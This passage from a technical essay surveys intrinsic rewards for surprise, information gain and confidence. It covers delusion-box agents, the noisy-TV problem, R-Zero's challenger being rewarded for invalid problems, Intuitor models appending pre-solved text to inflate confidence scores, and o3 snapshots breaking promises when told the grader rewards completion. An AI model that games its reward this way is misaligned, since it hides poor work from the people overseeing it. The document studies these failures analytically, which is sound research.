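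Strong preferences can prevent this. If $\tilde p$ gives darkness a probability of 90% and each face 1/60, $G$ is 0.11 for darkness and 2.30 for the die, so the agent stays in the dark. In general, it throws the die when its preferences give the six faces more total probability than darkness. If the agent has no preference among observations, plans can differ only in the information term. If it also sees the state perfectly, it behaves like an agent rewarded for surprise.

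Expected free energy protects the agent from noise that carries no information about the state, but not from toys like the die. *Curious Inferences* doesn't discuss this case. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* attributes the escape from the dark room to the agent's preferences instead, and in these calculations the preferences determine whether the agent chooses the room or the die.

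### The delusion box

Instead of seeking a dark room, an agent could make its observations predictable by rewriting them. Ring and Orseau consider an agent with this ability in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program $d$. The environment produces an observation $o^e$, and a "delusion box" passes $d(o^e)$ to the agent. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always outputs the same symbol.

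They compare four ideal agents. One maximizes a reward signal that arrives with its observations, so it programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, it does this by the time it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box existing, which is two thirds for an average reward of 0.5. Another agent's goal is defined by a certain string of observations, so it programs the box to produce that string.

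The third agent earns 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. An ideal predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ mistakes before it has learned an environment $q$ with prior probability $\rho(q)$. Suppose the agent's exact world has a prior probability of $2^{-1000}$, while all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined probability of $2^{-10}$. Learning its exact world would take about 1,000 mistakes, but the agent should be confident that it has a box after about 10. It then uses the box to feed itself a constant stream of observations and makes no more mistakes. It has to blind itself completely to do this, whereas the reward-maximizer needs to overwrite only its reward signal.

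If the environment can also rewrite the blinded agent's program, a rewrite could remove the agent's predictable stream. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that the agent would come to act much like one whose only aim is to survive. But to survive, it may need information about threats, and getting that information means making prediction errors. A language model rewarded for confidence could have a milder form of the blinded agent's fault, since it can write text that is easy for it to predict.

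The fourth agent seeks knowledge, so it prefers histories to which it gave a low prior probability. Suppose there are eight equally likely deterministic worlds. The agent's utility rises to −1/8 once it knows which world is real, but stays at −1 if it chooses a constant stream from the box, because every hypothesis predicts that stream. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box.

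Their argument strictly covers only an agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that their arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs either.

The conclusion about the knowledge-seeking agent also depends on whether the box can produce randomness. Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent may prefer the real environment if it can't predict that environment and the box's programs can't generate random observations. In Ring and Orseau's definition, the program is a fixed function, so it has no source of randomness. If it had one, the argument would fail. Ten random bits from the box would raise the agent's utility to −1/1,024, well above the −1/8 it gets from learning everything about the eight worlds,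 so the agent would use the box to generate noise.

This knowledge-seeker is an entropy-seeking agent, so it has the usual attraction to noise, which a reward for information gain would avoid. If the agent has limited computing power, even a box without randomness might be enough to surprise it. The agent could program the box to run a calculation too long for the agent to predict, and each digit of the answer would be a surprise.

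Hibbard's remedy is to define the agent's goal in terms of the world it infers from its observations. In his example, three on-off variables follow a rule with a 1% chance of error at each step. The agent sees two of them and earns utility for matching the third. It is right 99% of the time if it keeps observing the world, but eventually does no better than chance if it replaces its observations with made-up ones. It therefore keeps its real observations, but only because the world keeps changing at random. It would not have this reason to keep observing a deterministic world that it had fully learned.

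### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

Some researchers have combined seeking surprise with avoiding it, because the first fails around noise and the second fails in calm places. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) has two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy earns SMiRL's reward for familiar observations. The Explore policy earns the negative of Control's reward, so it learns to leave the agent in places that Control can't make familiar.

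Fickinger and colleagues also calculated how noise distorts exploration when an agent simply maximizes the entropy of its observations. If it can reach every state freely and state $i$ produces observations with entropy $h_i$, the best share of time to spend there is

$$\mu_i=\frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}.$$

In a building with nine unchanging rooms and one room with a television that shows 30 equally likely channels, the agent would spend 30/39, or 77%, of its time in the room with the television.

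In the two-policy game, Explore earns little reward by taking the agent to the television if Control can then move it away. Fickinger and colleagues proved that the game leads the agent to cover all the underlying states evenly, provided Control can reach suitable quiet states. They report that their agents explored more effectively than RND and SMiRL agents and scored higher when transferred to Atari games and *Doom*.

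The condition about quiet states matters because if leaving a noisy place takes longer than Control's turn, Explore has a reason to go there every time. Control can also go too far in avoiding surprise. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, it learns to take a key and lock the door to a room of randomly moving objects. This keeps the agent away from a distraction, but the same move would keep it out of a room with something to learn.

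Hugessen and colleagues use one policy and choose its objective afresh for each episode. At the end of an episode they compute the entropy $H_m$ of the states the agent visited and compare it with $H_{\text{rand}}$, the entropy for an agent acting at random:

$$f_m=\left|\frac{H_m-H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|.$$

A simple learning rule usually picks whichever objective has produced the larger $f_m$, but sometimes tries the other. The idea is that an agent that can push entropy far above or below the random level must be controlling its surroundings.

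In the static maze, the adaptive agent learned to seek surprise and found the goal consistently, as the purely surprise-seeking agent did. On a large map with butterflies, avoiding surprise changed the entropy more than seeking it did, so $f_m$ favored avoiding surprise, which leads the agent to catch the butterflies. On a small map, the two objectives changed the entropy by about the same amount, so $f_m$ gave little guidance. Hugessen and colleagues report skillful behavior in some standard games, but not all.

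The formula can also count noise as control. Suppose one of an agent's five actions presses a button that shows a random picture from a set of 30, and the other four leave the screen blank. An agent acting at random sees a stream with 1.70 bits of entropy. Always pressing the button raises this to 4.91 bits, a change of 188%, while never pressing it lowers the entropy to zero, a change of 100%. Because the increase is the larger change, the formula selects surprise-seeking, and the agent keeps pressing the button.

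## Do language models trained on uncertainty rewards game them?

Problems with checked answers are scarce, so since 2025 researchers have trained language models with rewards that don't require such problems, or that help models learn more from the ones available. Some of these methods reward a model for uncertainty, some for information or surprise, and some for its own confidence. In training, the model usually writes several responses to one prompt, a formula scores each, and the algorithm makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

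### Problems that split the solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model and no training problems. One copy, the challenger, writes mathematics problems. The other, the solver, answers each problem ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger earns

$$r = 1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for problems worded like others in the batch. The reward peaks when half the answers agree, which should happen at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver then trains on the problems where three to seven of its ten answers agreed. It earns 1 for giving the most common answer and 0 for any other.

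This loop never uses the true answer, so a wrongly labelled problem earns as much as a correctly labelled one. The challenger's easiest strategy is to write problems that have no definite answer. Suppose a problem leaves out a condition and the solver picks at random between two readings. The solver's ten answers rarely split exactly evenly, so the average reward is about 0.75. A sound problem that the solver gets right half the time, with a different mistake each time it fails, also earns about 0.75. The challenger can therefore use ambiguous problems as a noisy TV, collecting reward from the solver's random choices. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts the method to images, also criticizes the reward for capturing only how confused the solver is.

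Huang and colleagues had stronger models check the labels of a solver with 4 billion parameters, using separate samples for each checker:

| Round | Average mathematics score | Labels right according to GPT-4o | Labels right according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% |

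The solver improved for three rounds while its labels got steadily worse. Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels alone caused the later decline. Their smallest model started to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, so they suspect that training a model on its own output also narrows it.

Label accuracy can also fall because sound problems got harder, so a fall alone doesn't show gaming. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked for unsound problems directly by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge 200 of the challenger's problems from each round. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round problems that passed the agreement filter, it was 27.64%.

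These figures imply that an invalid problem was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass. In this version, a problem passed if 30% to 80% of the answers agreed, which earns the challenger at least 0.4 before the repetition penalty. The challenger was therefore rewarded more reliably for invalid problems than for valid ones. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove ambiguous problems because they produce little agreement. The filter does remove a problem that scatters the answers ten ways, but not one that splits them two ways.

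Li and colleagues also measured how much the invalid problems harmed training. They trained one solver on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid ones repaired. The first solver averaged 46.54 on seven benchmarks, and the second averaged 49.91. GPT-5.6 Sol made the repairs and may have improved the problems in other ways, although Li and colleagues tried to keep the subject and difficulty the same.

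This is good evidence that worthless problems earn an uncertainty reward in practice, but weaker evidence that the reward caused all of the increase, because it is also easier to make a mistake when writing a hard problem. The result also doesn't suggest that the challenger planned to exploit the reward. The challenger is instructed to write new competition-style problems, and the instructions don't mention the reward, so reinforcement is a likelier explanation than planning.

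### Rewording, and a solver that can refuse

The challenger can also keep getting rewarded by rewording the same problem, because the repetition penalty compares only wording. In the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of 200 problems sampled from the solver's training pool. The penalty's clustering method had split the largest type into 22 groups, so each version looked rare. *R-Diverse* (2026) also points out that the penalty compares problems only within the current batch, so the challenger can return to old types in later rounds.

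Li and colleagues' fix, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reply "invalid" to flawed problems. If more than half of the solver's nine replies to a problem are "invalid", the challenger's reward is negative. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each problem with eight others from the batch, and the reward drops to zero if any of them is the same type. A problem passes this test about 43% of the time if its type makes up 10% of the batch, and about 6% of the time if its type makes up 30%.

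From the fourth round to the tenth, between 94.5% and 97.5% of R-Quest's problems were valid, and its score peaked at 51.92 in the tenth. By then, R-Zero's score had fallen to 34.60, below the untrained model's 46.17. The share of R-Zero's problems that were valid had recovered to 49.0%, but the solver's most common answer was right on only 2.06% of those valid problems, counting missing and unresolved answers as wrong. Invalid problems therefore can't fully explain the collapse. When Li and colleagues removed only the validity check from R-Quest, performance still collapsed late in training. Without the novelty check, it declined more mildly.

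Under R-Quest, the easiest way left for the challenger to game the reward is to write a problem with a flaw that the solver overlooks. On 297 held-out problems, with one reply to each, the final solver caught 86.36% of the invalid ones. Its success rates on valid and invalid problems averaged 72.93%, so it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. The check now errs mostly by rejecting valid problems. The challenger earns nothing for these and has no reason to write more of them, as happens when a noise floor is set too high.

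A designer can avoid relying on the solver's judgment by choosing tasks that a computer can check. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves coding tasks. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the environment validates each task and supplies the correct answer. An ambiguous task therefore shouldn't get through. But running the code can't show whether a task is worth learning. For example, a program could scramble a number thoroughly and print the last binary digit, like a small version of the encryption machine. The answer is definite, but a solver that can't work through the scrambling would guess right half the time, so any reward that peaks at 50% success would reach its maximum. Such a reward leaves room for this problem, though it was not observed in these experiments.

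Checking answers doesn't guarantee faster progress either. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's best score was 49.9, against 46.4 for Absolute Zero, which checks answers. Grounding in reality seems to matter more over longer runs. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a systematic study in which self-play collapsed by default whenever either the training-data filter or the grounding of the reward failed.

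### Can a search agent profit by losing the answer first?

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, reward agents that answer questions by searching the web over several turns. After turn $t$, they calculate the log-probability that the model would give the correct answer $a$ to question $q$, averaged over the pieces of text in the answer. With $o_{\le t}$ for everything the agent has written and read so far, the reward is the increase:

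$$r_t=\log\pi(a\mid q,o_{\le t})-\log\pi(a\mid q,o_{\le t-1}).$$

The agent also earns a reward for its final answer. Because the formula contains the correct answer, the agent earns nothing for a page of random facts unless the page makes that answer more probable.

Suppose the probability starts at 20%, drops to 5% after a misleading search, and then rises to 40%. The two rewards are −1.39 and 2.08, for a total of 0.69. Going straight from 20% to 40% also earns 0.69. The middle value cancels, as it does with signed learning progress, and delay doesn't affect the total because the discount factor is 1.

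The cancellation is exact only for the raw rewards. Before training on them, Wang and colleagues subtract the average gain $\mu$ across all the turns in the group of responses and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$. If a response has $N$ search turns and a raw total of $G$, its total becomes

$$\frac{G-N\mu}{\sigma}.$$

A detour that adds one turn and ends at the same probability therefore changes the total by $-\mu/\sigma$. If searches help on average, $\mu$ is positive and the detour lowers the total. On a question where searches tend to mislead, $\mu$ is negative and every extra turn raises the total, even one that leaves the probability unchanged.

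If the designer rewarded rises in the probability of the correct answer but ignored falls, an agent that went from 20% to 5% and then to 40% would receive 2.08, three times as much as one that went directly from 20% to 40%. *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this risk "pump-and-dump" and blocks it by rewarding only gains above the highest level reached so far. Both paths then receive 0.69. However, the agent no longer loses reward when the probability falls after its peak. An agent that goes from 20% to 40% and then to 5% keeps its 0.69, whereas Wang and colleagues' raw reward would total −1.39. The separate reward for a correct final answer has to discourage such falls.

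An agent could more easily raise the correct answer's probability without finding anything. The model calculates this probability after reading its own notes, so the agent could list ten plausible answers there, including the right one. If the list raised the right answer's probability from 1% to 10%, the agent would receive a reward of 2.3 without a useful search. *CIGPO* (2026) calculates a similar reward with a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training but might still reward the list.

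Wang and colleagues tested whether their information reward works on its own. On seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5 with only the information reward, 51.9 with only the final-answer reward, and 60.2 with both. They conclude that the information reward isn't subject to reward hacking. The result is evidence against severe gaming, which should have lowered the score. It doesn't rule out milder forms, because an agent that pads its notes with candidates could still answer well.

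*InfoPO* removes the correct answer from the formula. It trains agents to clear up vague requests, and credits a turn when the user's reply changes what the agent is likely to do next. The change doesn't have to be useful, so an agent could earn credit by asking the user to pick a number and then naming a file after it.

### Discoveries that surprise only the model

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, use surprise to decide which scientific hypotheses to test. The system, built partly at the Allen Institute for AI, gives a language model a dataset and no research question. The model proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it. To measure belief, the system asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. If it answers "true" $k$ times before and $k'$ times after, its two beliefs are

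$$\text{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{Beta}(1+k+k',\;1+2n-k-k').$$

A Beta distribution represents belief about the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Surprise is the information gain from the first belief to the second, and it counts only if the average belief crosses one half.

A badly calibrated starting belief inflates this score. Suppose $n=10$ and the model answers "true" all ten times after seeing the experiment, so $k'=10$. If four of its first ten answers were "true", the surprise is 1.9 nats. If none were, it is 5.6 nats, so the same result scores almost three times as high when the model started out confidently wrong. The search itself uses a simpler reward, 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise, so there bad calibration produces extra discoveries. A fact that every specialist knows counts as a discovery if the model had it wrong, and so does a result produced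 by a bug in the analysis code if the model believes it.

Another weakness of the crossing rule is that it counts any later imbalance as a crossing if the model's first answers split exactly evenly. If an experiment reveals nothing and the model gives ten independent random answers before it and ten after, the system would record a surprise about 39% of the time.

AutoDiscovery doesn't train the model, so the model can't learn to exploit the reward for surprise. The search could still end up exploiting it, because it devotes more of its budget to lines of inquiry that have produced surprises. If the model keeps misreading one column of a dataset and getting surprising results, the search could keep returning to that column.

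Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, the system found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. That comparison counts what surprised the model itself, so it can't show whether the count was inflated. A study of more than 500 hypotheses with human experts is a better test. The experts were also surprised by 67% of the discoveries that surprised the model. The other third seem to reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues use the model as the observer for simplicity, and expect its knowledge to approach that of people.

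### Rewards for being sure

Other researchers pay for the opposite. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduce Intuitor, which rewards a model only for its own confidence. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Write $p_i$ for these probabilities at position $i$ of response $o$, and $U$ for the distribution that treats all tokens equally. The reward is

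$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_i).$$

This reward has no upper limit. If the favorite token has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the rest share $\varepsilon$ equally, each term is about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so cutting $\varepsilon$ tenfold always adds another 2.3 nats. Because the reward is an average over the response, the simplest way to raise it is to add predictable text.

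Zhao and colleagues saw a model do this when a frozen copy of the original model calculated the scores. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to append a second problem that was already solved. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This is the clearest example of gaming in these experiments, because the added text had no purpose except to raise the score.

Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploit when the model being trained calculated its own scores. On the MATH500 benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% after this training, compared with 63.6% after training on true answers and 54.4% before any of this training. Because the scorer changes during training, the model has no fixed weakness to exploit, but the formula still favors predictable text, so the protection may depend on the details of training. Training collapsed under two similar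 methods, one that rewarded low entropy and another in which Zhao and colleagues optimized confidence directly as a loss function instead of using it to compare responses.

Agreement between answers is a coarser measure of confidence. Zhao and colleagues also tried treating the model's most common answer as the truth, and the model scored 63.6% on MATH500, the same as with true answers. With longer training, a model can fall into what *CoVerRL* calls a "consensus trap", in which its answers become more alike until it confidently repeats its systematic errors.

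At first a wrong majority answer does limited damage, because most of the other wrong answers differ from it and rightly earn nothing. As the answers converge, more of them match the wrong one and earn the reward. In one run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of responses that received the correct reward fell from about 95% to 80%, while the accuracy of the majority answers stayed near 70%. CoVerRL trains the same model to verify answers as well as produce them, and discards majority answers that fail the check.

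R-Zero's solver is also rewarded for agreement. The challenger is therefore rewarded for finding disagreement and the solver for removing it, and both can earn their rewards even when the solver's answers are wrong.

### Do any models pursue the reward itself?

Reinforcement alone could have produced every trick described so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training can also produce a model that works out what its reward is and aims for it. It uses a version of the test suggested earlier, in which the agent learns of a new source of reward.

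Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Fine-tuning on documents has an advantage over stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

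The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of the gap between its two copies came from the one that learned the grader rewards honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities changed little.

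Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. The average shift towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

Højmark and colleagues studied graders of coding and honesty, so their results don't show that any model pursues an uncertainty reward. They also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. But they show that training can make behavior depend on beliefs about the reward, so the difficulty of finding a trick by chance may offer less protection. R-Zero's challenger presumably had to produce ambiguous problems by chance before training could reinforce them, whereas a model that adjusts its behavior to its grader could start writing them as soon as it inferred the reward formula.

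## Which of these behaviours would an agent avoid if it valued information only for its decisions?

All the agents described so far get reward for information itself or for its opposite, whether or not they can use it. Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a choice, so a fact that changes no choice is worth nothing, however surprising it is.

Suppose an agent has to choose an act $a$, whose utility $U(a)$ depends on something it doesn't know. It can choose now, or it can see some evidence $e$ first. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after the evidence minus that of choosing before it:

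$$\text{VOI}=\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

Suppose a prize of 10 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent may open one box or take a guaranteed 8. Opening a box at random is worth 5 on average, so the agent takes the 8. If it could first find out which box holds the prize, it would get 10, so that information is worth 2. Finding out which of 30 channels a nearby television is showing would be worth nothing, because the agent would take the 8 whatever the channel.

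### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never has a negative value. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should bet on a horse using its probability of winning given a lot of evidence rather than a little, if both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces several earlier versions of Good's answer, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

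The proof takes three steps. Let $a^*$ be the best act before the evidence. After any result $e$ the agent can still choose $a^*$, so its best choice is at least as good:

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U(a^*)\mid e].$$

Next, we average both sides over the possible results, using the agent's own probabilities. The left side becomes the expected utility of choosing after the evidence. The right side becomes $\mathbb{E}[U(a^*)]$, the expected utility of choosing now, because a Bayesian agent's new expectations average to its old expectation. The difference therefore can't be negative.

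*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that the value of information is zero exactly when an act that was best beforehand stays best after every result the agent might see. In that case, if looking lowers the agent's payoff by $c$, the value becomes $-c$. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (Field and Bonsall, 2018) applies this to animals and suggests that it may help explain why they evolved to shut out their surroundings during sleep.

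The theorem concerns what the agent expects, so an unlucky result can still mislead it into opening the wrong box. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem holds only if looking doesn't affect the outcome or the available acts, and if the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list other ways the theorem can fail, such as when other people respond to the agent getting the information.

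### The behaviors one by one

Watching noise has no value to an agent that satisfies these conditions, because no picture on the screen changes what it should do. If watching has no downside, the agent is indifferent and might watch for a while. Usually, though, watching delays other rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching static for 100 steps before collecting a prize of 10 cuts the prize's present value to about 3.7.

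The agent would also avoid causing noise, such as by toppling a tower of blocks to see where they land. If none of its decisions depend on where the blocks land, finding out is worth nothing, and toppling the tower takes effort and destroys something the agent might have used.

Making something uncertain again can make later information valuable, but only by first making the agent worse off. Suppose the agent knows which box holds the prize, so it expects 10. If it shuffles the boxes, it is back to taking the sure 8. If it then looks inside, it expects 10 again. Looking gains 2, but shuffling lost 2, so repeating the cycle gains nothing. Rolling a die that nobody is betting on doesn't change what the agent expects at any point, because no decision depends on how the die lands.

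The same goes for a secret that the agent makes for itself. Revealing the key to a million encrypted zeros greatly shortens the agent's records but gives it no information it can use. The shorter record frees some memory, but only memory that the agent filled by recording the encrypted stream. If the agent encrypts something useful, such as a map, it lowers its expected utility until it decrypts the map.

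Forgetting affects expected utility in the same way as the shuffle. If an agent forgets where the prize is, its expected utility falls from 10 to 8, and relearning the location only brings it back to 10. In general, a cycle that returns an agent to the same knowledge and the same options also returns it to the same expected utility, minus any utility lost along the way. Forgetting useless facts can still be worthwhile if it frees memory.

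An agent that values information only for its decisions may leave a great deal undiscovered, and it can do badly if judged by how much evidence it acquires. For example, it has no reason to inspect a machine if no decision depends on whether the machine's alarm will ever ring.

### When noise, damage or ignorance is worth having

Randomness can be valuable against an opponent. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player whose opponent can predict every move loses 1 per round, whereas a player who flips the coin breaks even on average, so the flip is worth 1 per round. It is valuable because the opponent doesn't know the result, and one flip per round is enough, so the player has no reason to collect more randomness.

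Some experiments have to damage what they test. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and reports that it is fine, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. This is absurd with only one match, but striking one from a whole box is a sensible way to check the rest. Suppose a hiker's matches are either all dry or all damp, with equal probability. A new box costs 3, and having no fire is a loss of 10. Without a test, the hiker buys a new box and loses 3. If the hiker strikes one match first and buys a new box only if it fails, the average loss is 1.5. The test is worth 1.5, less the value of one match.

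An agent that values information only for its decisions would therefore knock over the tower to find out whether it could bear a load, if the answer were worth more to it than the tower. This is reasonable only if its utility function counts everything the experiment destroys. If the designer left the tower out of that function, the agent would knock it down even if the answer were barely useful.

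Ignorance can also be valuable. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first read a free summary that names the novel's villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so it is rational not to read the summary. Reading it changes what reading the novel would be like, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. By the same reasoning, someone who could forget the villain's name might want to forget it before rereading the novel.

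In games, information can harm the player who receives it because other players act differently when they know he will have it. Suppose Ann and Bob divide 10 by each making a high or a low demand. One high and one low demand give 7 and 3, two low demands give 5 each, and two high demands give nothing. If neither sees the other's demand, in one equilibrium each demands high 40% of the time and expects 4.2. Now suppose Bob will see Ann's demand before making his own, and Ann knows this. She demands high, and Bob's best response is to demand low and take 3, which is less than the 4.2 he expected without the information. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) proved that almost any game can have a negative value of information at the margin, unless there are limits on how the game may change.

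If Ann doesn't know that Bob can see her demand, she still demands high 40% of the time. Bob then gets 3 when she does and 7 when she doesn't, for an average of 5.4. So Bob gains from seeing her demand, but loses when Ann knows he can see it. *The positive value of information* (Neyman, 1991) argues that this is why comparing the equilibria of two separate games is a mistake. It shows that when both games are parts of one larger game, a player can't be worse off in equilibrium if only their own information improves.

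*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyzes a game in which a player can buy a chance of learning the opponent's move. A little information helps the buyer, but if the buyer can get too much of it cheaply, the opponent switches to a safer strategy. The buyer would then prefer to make a commitment, visible to the opponent, to ignore the information and randomize instead.

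A similar effect can arise when someone predicts the agent's choice. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would take if they had no evidence, and puts \$1 in it. A second observer offers a note that names the right box 90% of the time. The person expects to get the dollar without the note, but expects 90 cents with it because they would follow it.

The theorem can also fail for agents without exact probabilities. Suppose an agent judges each act by its worst-case expected value, and can either take a sure 4 or make a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin has landed heads. The bet is worth 5, so the agent bets. A second coin has a completely unknown bias, and someone offers to tell the agent whether the two coins match. If they match, the chance that the fair coin shows heads equals the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to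 1. If they differ, the chance is equally uncertain. Either answer cuts the bet's worst-case value to zero, so the agent takes the 4. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise beliefs. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) adds that a worst-case agent can't lose in this way if it is free to adopt a policy that ignores the evidence.

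An agent that values information only for its decisions would therefore sometimes randomize, break things or avoid learning, but it would do so for a particular gain and stop when that gain ended.

### Paying an agent for the difference

It might seem natural to turn the value of information into an intrinsic reward, so that the agent earns more for useful discoveries. But an agent that acts on this value behaves differently from one that receives it as payment. In the two-box case, suppose the agent can destroy the sure 8 before it looks inside:

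| Options | Best choice without looking | Best choice after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes and the sure 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Two boxes only | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An agent rewarded for the difference would destroy the 8, because that raises its reward from 2 to 5. The information is the same and leads to the same prize. The only change is that the agent would do worse without it.

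An agent that maximizes utility gains nothing by this. If the look is certain to work, the agent ends up with 10 either way, so even a slight loss of utility from destroying the 8 is enough to stop it. If the look might fail, it strictly prefers to keep the 8 as a fallback. With a one-in-ten chance of failure, it expects $0.9\times10+0.1\times8=9.8$ if it keeps the 8 and 9.5 if it doesn't.

Suppose the designer adds the reward for information gain to the utility with weight $\eta$. The agent then compares $9.8+1.8\eta$ with $9.5+4.5\eta$, and destroys the 8 whenever $\eta$ is above one ninth. If the look never fails, any positive weight is enough to make the agent destroy it.

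How general is this trick? Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, studies which changes to a decision problem make information worth more. Let $p$ be the probability that the prize is in the left box. The best expected utility with and without the sure 8 is

$$V(p)=\max\{10p,\;10(1-p),\;8\},\qquad \hat V(p)=\max\{10p,\;10(1-p)\}.$$

Whitmeyer proved that a change makes every piece of evidence at least as valuable as before, whatever the agent's starting beliefs, if and only if $\hat V-V$ is convex. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Here $\hat V-V$ is 0 at both $p=0$ and $p=0.2$, and $-3$ at $p=0.5$. The straight line from the first point to the last is at $-1.2$ when $p=0.2$, which is below the curve, so $\hat V-V$ is not convex.

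Destroying the 8 must therefore make some evidence less valuable. Suppose the agent starts at $p=0.2$ and can see a clue that is equally likely to move it to 0.1 or 0.3. With the sure 8 available, the clue is worth 0.5, because at 0.1 the agent opens the right-hand box and expects 9, and at 0.3 it takes the 8. Without the sure 8, it opens the right-hand box in both cases, so the clue is worth nothing. Whitmeyer shows that removing useful options never makes all evidence more valuable if any of the originally useful options remain. An agent rewarded for the difference would therefore benefit from destroying the safe option only in some situations, and would benefit most when it was very unsure and about to learn a lot.

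Raising the stakes is more reliable. Whitmeyer also shows that multiplying all payoffs by a number greater than 1 makes every piece of evidence at least as valuable as before, and that adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change its value. Suppose the agent could double every payoff and subtract 12. The sure 8 becomes 4, the prize becomes 8, and an empty box becomes $-12$. The value of looking rises from 2 to 4, so the agent rewarded for the value of information accepts. The agent that maximizes utility refuses, because its best outcome has dropped from 10 to 8.

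Payment can also distort what one party tells another. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) considers a buyer who forecasts an event and rewards a seller, or an AI model, for information after seeing it. The event starts with a probability of 10%. The seller knows a claim that raises it to 40% and a correction that brings it back down to 20%. If the buyer's forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the buyer values the claim alone at 0.31 nats and the claim with its correction at 0.04, so the seller does better to withhold the correction. But under the 20% probability, which reflects everything the seller knows, hearing only the claim leaves the buyer about 0.05 nats worse off on average than hearing nothing.

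In *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) propose a way to use the value of information in training without adding it to the reward. Their example is a robot that must look behind a panel before unplugging some cables, because hundreds of steps later it will need to know which cable goes where. Ordinary training has difficulty connecting the look with the later success. Adding credit for the look on top of the task reward could count the same success twice.

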